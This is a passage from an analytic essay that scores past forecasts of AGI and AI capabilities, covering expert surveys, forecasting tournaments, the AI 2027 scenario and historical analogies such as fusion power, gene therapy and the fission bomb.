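A popular explanation for early dates is that people want to live to see AGI. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* proposed the Maes-Garreau law, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. In the version that Armstrong and Sotala tested, AI experts predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death.

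Armstrong and Sotala estimated the life expectancy of the people who made 55 predictions and compared it with the dates they gave. Only 12 of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the person's expected death. That is close to chance, since about 18% would fall that close if the gaps were spread evenly up to 30 years on either side of the expected death.

AI Impacts also tested the idea by correlating people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people expect AI to arrive near the end of their lives, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 should predict a wait of 50 years, and a 70-year-old should predict 10. That would produce a strong negative correlation, but the actual correlation was −0.017, almost zero.

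Many forecasters expect AGI within their lifetimes, as Minsky did in 1961. But anyone under about 50 who predicts AGI in 25 years will expect to live to see it, whether or not they hope to. The tests don't rule out other kinds of wishful thinking, such as wanting one's own research to succeed.

### How much the old failures prove

The founders' mistakes are good evidence that expertise in AI does not by itself make someone good at forecasting AGI. Simon, Good and Minsky understood the machines of their time as well as almost anyone, but their predictions were wrong by decades. Good allowed for uncertainty by giving a range in 1970, yet even the end of that range, 2004, was too early.

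Every past prediction of AGI whose date has expired was wrong, but these failures show little about how accurate forecasters are as a group. Until AGI arrives, no such prediction can have been right. If it arrives in 2040, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, even if most forecasters said 2040. The failures show only that those particular people expected AGI too early.

The collections also contain fewer independent forecasts than their size suggests. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in the AI Impacts version came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by futurists who mostly knew one another from 1990s mailing lists, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who share ideas can all make the same mistake, so five failed predictions by early AI scientists may provide little more evidence than one would.

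These people were also not all forecasting the same thing. Good described an ultraintelligent machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, while Minsky allowed that a few areas of intellect might remain beyond machines.

The technology has also changed. Most of the founders' programs followed hand-written rules and worked only on carefully simplified problems. In 1961 Shannon suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. The neural networks behind current AI, which learn from data, fit that description fairly well. The failure of hand-written programs to reach human-level intelligence is therefore not direct evidence that neural networks will fail too.

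The founders saw programs succeed at simple versions of a problem and assumed that the full problem was not much harder. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this the "first-step fallacy". Researchers can make the same mistake with any technology, so the founders' reasoning is more relevant to current forecasts than their technology is.

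## How AI forecasts made since 2016 have turned out

AI forecasters since 2016 have a much better record than the field's founders. Many gave dates or probabilities for narrow, checkable events, and dozens of the outcomes are now known. When researchers and superforecasters were wrong about AI's capabilities, they usually underestimated them. But several famous predictions overstated AI's effect on jobs and companies.

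### Milestones in the surveys of researchers

Respondents to the first ESPAI, in 2016, forecast when HLMI would arrive and when AI would manage each of 32 narrow tasks. They expected AI to manage 20 of the tasks within ten years (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). That period ended in mid-2026. The table shows two tasks from the 2016 survey and two from the 2023 survey, with the year by which each group of respondents gave AI a 50% chance of managing the task.

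| Milestone | Survey | Year of 50% chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | Met by about 2023 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Fine-tune an open language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Probably met by the end of 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Met in 2026 |

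Chatbots could do the first two by the time GPT-4 came out in 2023, so researchers were slightly too cautious about both. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model extra training for some purpose. The best evidence on whether AI can do this comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning an older language model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. But RE-Bench supplies some starting code, and the score covers only five of the seven problems, so a strict judge might want better evidence.

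The 2016 group also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, which was the more likely outcome under that forecast. The 2023 group gave it the same chance of arriving by 2027, so that forecast can be checked next year.

We can't tell from four milestones that AI has met whether researchers were too cautious in general, because that selection leaves out any milestones whose predicted dates passed without success. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks more systematically. By his count, researchers had expected AI to meet nine milestones by March 2023, and it had met ten. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from giving every milestone a 50% chance.

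Levermore then tested whether the researchers' forecasts were consistently too early or too late. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected each task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected each task sooner by the same factor. So up to early 2023, researchers' timing of narrow tasks was about right on average.

That score is not very precise. Levermore had to judge whether AI had met loosely worded milestones, and he could count only what companies had made public. When he changed his mind about two milestones, playing StarCraft and explaining moves in games, the score went from 0.19 to 0.21.

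### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The largest known error in the surveys concerns mathematics. Researchers expected that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, until the 2050s. AI solved one of them 21 months after the December 2024 survey.

That problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the proof using an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language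 that lets a computer check every step.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

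Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two tools confirmed that the theorem proved is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the logic. The Lean community certified the proof as correct.

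Under the survey question, AI had to solve such a problem "without more input from humans". OpenAI's mathematicians directed their agents, and Alpöge worked alongside Claude, so a strict reader could argue that neither proof counts. But Grace and colleagues also told respondents to count a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to. By that standard, AI may have met the milestone before September 2026. Even under the strictest reading, AI has 24 years left to meet it before the group's date.

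A rough calculation shows how surprising this was. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of success is the same every year and reaches 50% after 27 years, as the 2023 group's forecast did. The chance of success within the first three years is then

$$1 - 0.5^{3/27} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7%. The group's actual figure may have been higher, since the averaged forecast includes some people who expected success very soon. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, also gave a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027, and called his estimate "woefully off".

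Researchers also got the order wrong. They expected HLMI in 2047, three years before AI would solve a famous problem in mathematics, but AI solved the problem while it still could not do every task that people do. If they had underestimated the speed of all progress by the same factor, HLMI would have come first. The error is a reason to expect HLMI before 2047, but it also shows that researchers are poor judges of which tasks will be hard for AI. They could be underestimating the difficulty of other tasks that HLMI requires.

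A related milestone is harder to score. The 2023 group expected that by 2045 AI would be able to routinely think of and prove its own theorems, at a level worthy of top journals. Solving famous problems that people posed decades ago meets only part of that requirement.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the XPT asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers, including several on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

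| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025. Experts gave these four results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress.

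If the four questions were independent, this set of results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The experts' true advantage is much smaller, because better language models helped with all four, so someone who underestimated language models in general would do badly on every question.

It is also unclear whether the experts knew more about AI or were just more optimistic about technology. Forecasts of climate technology from the same tournament suggest that optimism played a part. Experts in each field expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32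 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two very simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

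Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple methods do well on both, so this result doesn't mean that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold. The institute's summary doesn't compare the methods separately on AI questions.

The institute had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. But the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100, including from AI, were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore gave no reason to favor either the most worried or the least worried people in this group.

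The tournament's forecasts of AGI by 2030 are still unresolved. Experts gave it a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%. The two groups' scores will differ much only if AGI arrives by then, because otherwise both will be almost perfect.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast how AI would do that year, and received 421 responses. These forecasters are especially relevant because at least half expected AGI soon. According to Epoch AI, half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, but usually five years or less.

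| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
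| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(The revenue figures are annualized, meaning that they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

The forecasters were close on most of the tests. They expected too much progress in fixing software and too little in cybersecurity, where some thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. Their revenue forecasts were much further off, and too low. The starting figure they were shown was out of date, but that doesn't account for the whole error. Many of those who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

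The combined forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect largely because most people had seen a year's worth of expected progress before they answered. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already above what the median forecaster who answered before the announcement had expected for the end of 2025. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 275 answered after the announcement.

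AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI's own risk ratings of its models would rise. Forecasters gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, though three questions are too few to measure skill. On the weapons question, many forecasters had focused on whether AI could invent a new threat, and did not expect it to give useful help to people with only basic training.

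### What the LEAP panel expected

The LEAP panel's members hold a wider range of views on AGI, and they underestimated progress by more. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has compared its forecasts with the results. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, a level Todd had not expected until about 2030.

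The panel made its forecasts more than half a year after the AI Digest survey, so its members had more information, but their forecasts were much less accurate on this test. This is some of the clearest evidence that people who expected AGI soon better understood where AI was going in the short term.

The results on other questions point the same way:

- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the panel's average. AI scored 53% a year before that date.
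- Most panelists expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR's measurements reached that level in April. (The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person.)
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was $100 billion by July.
- Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

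Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of the questions have not formally closed. He also found areas where forecasters hadn't been too cautious, since most had correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and he blames his low forecasts partly on choosing those midpoints.

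He also wrongly treated a rise of a few percentage points as small. An increase from 2% to 4% on a test roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does one from 10% to 20%, but an increase from 10% to 12% raises the odds by less than a quarter. Steady progress therefore looks slow while scores are near zero and very fast through the middle of the scale, so extending the early scores in a straight line gives a forecast that is far too low.

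### Forecasters who expected very rapid progress

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, made some of the boldest detailed forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

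Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade depends on how they combine the measures. They get 65% by averaging within categories first. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they think this is a worse guide. The grade for software tasks also depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of its published graph, which contained an error.

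Some predictions were too slow and others too fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. But the company's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

The scenario's final stage begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and when they adjusted their original estimate for this, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

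These dates assume that the rest of the scenario is right, which progress in 2025 can't confirm. The later stages depend on AI speeding up its own development, which had barely begun to affect progress in the period they graded. AI had sped up software research by less than the scenario predicted. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, so neither expected the scenario to happen on schedule.

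The forecasters graded their own predictions, though they published the details in a spreadsheet that others can check. Todd independently ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. But progress has run at three quarters of the speed it predicted, so the scenario was too optimistic overall. It looks accurate mainly because most other forecasts underestimated progress by more.

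Kokotajlo had an earlier success with an essay he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, imagining each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted excitement about chatbots and large revenues in 2023, a shift by 2025 from making models bigger to letting them work for longer before answering, and useful AI assistants in 2026. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, and the actual number was even higher.

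Other parts of the essay were wrong. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to divide Americans into separate online worlds, and he expected new factories to relieve the shortage of chips. He also thought developers would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead.

The essay gave no probabilities, so it has no Brier score. Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky to get the exact years right. The essay is also famous because so much of it came true, and few people reread the 2021 scenarios that did not. It shows that someone could foresee much of what happened by working out the next steps from existing technology, but one success can't show how often that approach works.

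### Predictions that were too optimistic

Some of the best-known predictions about AI since 2016 have failed because AI progressed more slowly than predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of those as missed. The fifth, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was correct.

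The earliest failed forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Radiologists were still in high demand in 2021. Hinton knew the technology as well as anyone, but reading scans is only part of the job. Radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for decisions. Hinton extended a prediction about one task to a whole occupation, and the surveys use the same distinction between tasks and occupations to separate HLMI from FAOL.

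Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which the Ledger counts as a miss. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. He has missed his own early dates often enough that his dates alone are weak evidence.

The other two misses are less clear. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The verdict depends on whether the forecast covers all code or only the code at companies like his, where AI spread much faster. Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. The word "may" makes that forecast hard to prove wrong, and companies were paying for agents that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September. But agents did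 not noticeably change how most companies worked.

The Ledger's four misses out of five seem to conflict with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd says people would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Part of the explanation is that a prediction that comes true a year late is scored as a miss on the Ledger. Such a prediction can still be a better guide than one that put the event ten years too late. The Ledger also selects the "loudest" predictions, which favors extreme claims over careful ones.

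In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That period ends in 2030, and Todd had seen no large effect on employment by October 2026. Job losses depend on what employers, customers and governments do as well as on the technology, so AI could advance as fast as Amodei expects without eliminating that many jobs.

Experts can also overestimate how useful AI already is. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced software developers do 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted a cut of nearly 40%. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but even afterwards they thought it had saved them time.

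The trial tested early-2025 tools on a small group, so it is weak evidence about current models. METR's follow-up suggested that AI had since begun to speed developers up, but that estimate was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. The original finding still matters for judging forecasts because the developers and the experts were wrong about the direction of an effect they could have observed at the time.

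In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, AI researcher Brundage (2018) gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 for a year of predictions about AI. He did best where he knew the area or could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a general sense that a topic was popular. His review suggests that relying on such impressions is one cause of excessive optimism.

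### Test scores and real work

Successful forecasts of test scores support early dates for AGI only if high scores mean that AI is close to doing people's jobs. A test usually gives AI a clear problem and a way to check the answer. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are "clean" in this sense. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many activities at once, and it often takes a long time to learn whether an idea was good, so a model can beat experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to do their jobs.

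In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted that AI would score higher on tests than people who expected HLMI later did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. So the 2025 results give almost no reason to prefer one group's HLMI dates over the other's.

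Forecasters who expect the same test scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil could expect the same test scores as Lifland but consider them weaker evidence that AI can do everything else, so more accurate forecasts of test scores cannot settle that disagreement.

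AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives what the project calls a naive reading in favor of the earlier date. The median AI Digest forecaster was about right on test scores and expected HLMI in 2030, so AI might be on track for that date. This would be a good argument if the forecasters had worked out their HLMI dates from test scores by a method known to be reliable, but nobody has been able to check such a method.

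AI's success in mathematics has a similar limitation as evidence. AI agents can try thousands of approaches to a proof and use a program like Lean to check which ones work. Few jobs provide such quick and certain feedback. No software can confirm whether a company chose the right strategy or a teacher explained something well. Success in mathematics is strong evidence that AI can find new ideas, which many skeptics doubted, but weaker evidence about work where mistakes are hard to detect.

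Revenue is some evidence that the gap between test scores and usefulness is closing, because customers pay for what AI does for them, although some of the money comes from companies that are only experimenting. Epoch AI discusses a common view that models become more impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates expect, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates expect. Revenue does not fit this view well. It grew almost twice as much as the AI Digest forecasters predicted, even though they were among the most optimistic people about AI. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

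But revenue can grow quickly while AI does a small share of work. If AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, people did about 94% without it, and assisting with a task is much easier than taking it over. Forecasts about whole jobs, such as how many projects AI can finish to a professional standard without help, would therefore be the most informative about AGI. Forecasters have a much shorter record on such questions than on test scores.

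## Other fields that expected dramatic results from a little more progress

People who doubt that AGI is near often compare it with fusion power, which some physicists in the 1950s thought was twenty years away. Those who expect AGI soon often mention the atomic bomb, which went from a laboratory discovery to a working weapon in less than seven years. People can find a famous case to support almost any view of AGI, so it helps to decide what makes a case relevant before looking at how it ended.

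Many people who expect AGI soon think that existing methods will produce it with more money and some improvement. A relevant comparison should therefore be a case where a sizeable part of a field said that a transformative result was close and needed only modest further work. This excludes lone enthusiasts, since almost every field has one, and fields that expected to need fifty years. The founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s come close to qualifying.

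Four of the six cases below slipped badly and two delivered, but several of them meet the test only in part.

### Cancer

In December 1969, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post*, *Mr. Nixon* (1969), telling the US president that he could cure cancer. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy and past president of the American Cancer Society, as saying, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber thought that only will, money and the kind of planning that had just put men on the moon were missing. The advertisement proposed conquering the disease by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

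The Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer had weak evidence for its optimism. It said drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and cause temporary remission in 17 more. By that count, no drug worked even temporarily for about 180 types.

Nobody seems to have polled cancer researchers on how close a cure was. The advertisement claimed that the top researchers had no doubt an answer could be found, which is weaker than saying it could be found by 1976. Much of the pressure came from campaigners. Solomon Garb, a doctor who co-chaired the committee, had recently published *A Cure for Cancer*, and the philanthropist Mary Lasker lobbied people around Nixon, as she described in an oral history for Columbia University. Some senior doctors objected to the plan, but not necessarily to the date. TIME's *The Politics of Cancer* quotes Philip Lee, chancellor of the University of California,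 San Francisco, who feared that a separate cancer agency would compete with other research for money and talent.

Nixon asked for an extra $100 million in January 1971, according to the chronology in the Cancer History Project's *Cancer Crusade* (2021), and signed the National Cancer Act that December. The act created a National Cancer Program, which a presidential panel would review each year. By 1976 the National Cancer Institute's budget had roughly tripled.

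But 1976 passed without a cure. That year, Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a gene in normal cells. Researchers were only starting to learn what cancer is, so Farber could not have known how much work remained. The moon landing was a poor comparison because engineers in 1961 already understood the physics of getting there.

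The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Much of that fall came from people smoking less, which had little to do with the search for a cure. About 70% of patients now survive at least five years, up from about half in the mid-1970s. Around 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year, compared with the 318,000 in the advertisement, although the population is now much larger and older.

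### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the sun. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that someone would find a way to control it "within the next two decades". In the same speech he called the technological problems formidable, according to a history by the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA (2008). But he also pointed out that Enrico Fermi had built the first fission reactor less than fifteen years earlier, so, like Farber, he was relying on a recent success with a different problem.

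Specialists were more cautious. At the next conference, in 1958, Peter Thonemann of the British program thought it might take ten years for a machine to release as much energy as it used. He expected it to take at least another ten to learn whether a fusion power station made economic sense. Edward Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, expected it to take longer still. An IAEA official wrote in an internal memorandum that industrial fusion was "very far away".

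Even cautious researchers could be too sure of their own results. Early in 1958 John Cockcroft, who led the British fusion research, said he was 90% certain that controlled fusion had taken place in a machine called Zeta. British newspapers celebrated a man-made sun. Within months, further measurements showed that the neutrons taken as evidence of fusion had another origin.

The mid-1970s fit the test better. Soviet physicists had greatly improved results with the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds hot gas in a magnetic field, and the oil crisis had made governments willing to pay. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US government's energy research agency, gave five dates for a demonstration reactor, depending on funding:

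| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|
| Steady research | Possibly never |
| Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| Aggressive | Late 1990s |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 |

The fusion plan put the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. It was unusually explicit about its conditions for a technology forecast, and people who quote it as "fusion by 2000" leave those conditions out.

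Congress adopted the goal in 1980 but did not provide the money to meet it. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that President Reagan declared the energy crisis over and that budgets fell through the 1980s and 1990s. GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* reported that funding was below what the law envisioned. In the two years to 1997, Congress cut the annual budget from $365 million to $225 million and ordered the closure of the country's main tokamak. The forecast of a reactor in the 1990s was conditional on funding that never came, so it remains untested.

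Lack of money may not fully explain fusion's delays, because well-funded projects have also run late. The National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, had steady funding from the US nuclear weapons program. In 2004 Dean gave its target for ignition as around 2010. It succeeded about twelve years late, on December 5, 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, has also had billions of dollars. Its partners once planned to switch it on in 2016, but their 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039.

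The 2022 experiment was also far from a working power station, because it used about a hundred times as much energy as it released. Its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver two megajoules. Several private companies promise electricity within a few years, but as of late 2026 no fusion plant sells any.

### Gene therapy

In September 1990, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took white blood cells from a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder, added a working copy of the faulty gene, and returned the cells to her. It seemed that if one broken gene caused a disease, supplying a working copy should cure it, and biologists were finding new disease genes every year.

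By June 1995, the NIH had approved 106 gene therapy trials and 597 people had taken part. The NIH was spending about $200 million a year on related research, and companies were probably spending more. Varmus, who by then directed the NIH, asked a panel to review the field. *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) found that no trial had definitively shown that gene therapy helped patients.

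The panel blamed researchers and their sponsors for a "mistaken and widespread perception" that the field was further along than it was. That phrase is some of the best evidence of how common the optimism had become, though it doesn't show how many scientists shared it. TIME's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?* reported that large drug companies were hurrying to buy gene therapy firms even though benefits to patients had been slow to appear. Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report* describes how some industry researchers resented the panel's tone.

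Orkin and Motulsky had identified the main obstacle as the lack of a good vector, usually a modified virus, to carry the gene into the right cells. All the existing vectors had serious shortcomings. Transferred genes often reached very few cells or stopped working, and hardly anyone was studying why. Nobody had yet used gene therapy to cure an inherited disease permanently, even in a mouse. In 1995, an outsider could have judged how close the field was better from the mouse results than from the number of trials or the amount of investment.

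In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified cold virus. His immune system had reacted violently to the virus. Regulators halted several trials, and the NIH working group report *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) proposed stricter reporting of serious harm.

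Gene therapy did eventually work. China and the European Union approved a few products earlier, and in 2017, 27 years after the first trial, the United States approved its first, including a treatment for an inherited form of blindness that used a safer virus. The 1995 panel members had all agreed that gene therapy had long-term promise, and had noted that bone marrow and organ transplants failed often for more than two decades before they became accepted treatments. They gave no date, but a forecast based on that comparison would have been better than one based on the excitement.

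### Molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If they worked, manufacturing would cost almost nothing and doctors could repair individual cells.

Drexler had a small, devoted following. The first conference of the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, drew about 150 people in 1989. MIT Technology Review reported that more than half of the talks were about policy, computing theory, social consequences and Drexler's own ideas. A startup called Zyvex set out to build an assembler. In 1993 *Wired* published a prediction, now in Elon University's database of early forecasts, that devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015 and that a million of the day's supercomputers could then fit in a pocket. A phone in 2015 had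 perhaps the computing power of a handful of those supercomputers.

Most chemists and materials scientists also expected great things from controlling matter at very small scales, but they mainly had new materials, electronics and medicines in mind. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, was the best known of them, and MIT Technology Review found a growing number of researchers who shared his confidence. Smalley thought assemblers were impossible because a robot arm that could place single atoms would itself be made of atoms. Its fingers would be too fat for the job, and the atoms they were moving would stick to them.

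Drexler answered that his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do in living cells, and so would not need such fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out much of the chemistry Drexler wanted. WOWIO's *Engines of Creation 2* reprints the exchange, which first appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. The Foresight Institute attributes Smalley's opposition partly to fear that public alarm about self-copying machines would threaten government funding. Even if that is true, his chemical objections needed an answer, and nobody could settle them by experiment because there was no assembler, or part of one, to test.

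No one has built an assembler, and governments have spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology that does not involve assemblers. The case fails the test as a comparison for AGI because only a small group, formed around the idea, believed in it strongly. It is more useful as a reminder to ask whether a confident group represents its field, a question that also applies to the AI safety leaders at the 2026 summit.

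### The fission bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way to do it. If one neutron could split a nucleus and release two more, the reaction would spread by itself. He patented the idea but knew of no element that would do this, and he spent years testing the wrong ones. In December 1938 he told the British navy, which held one of his patents in secret, that the patent was no longer worth keeping.

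That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were completing the experiments that revealed the fission of uranium. Rutherford had been right about every reaction he knew of, but fission proved him wrong. He could not have predicted it, and Szilard had not predicted it either.

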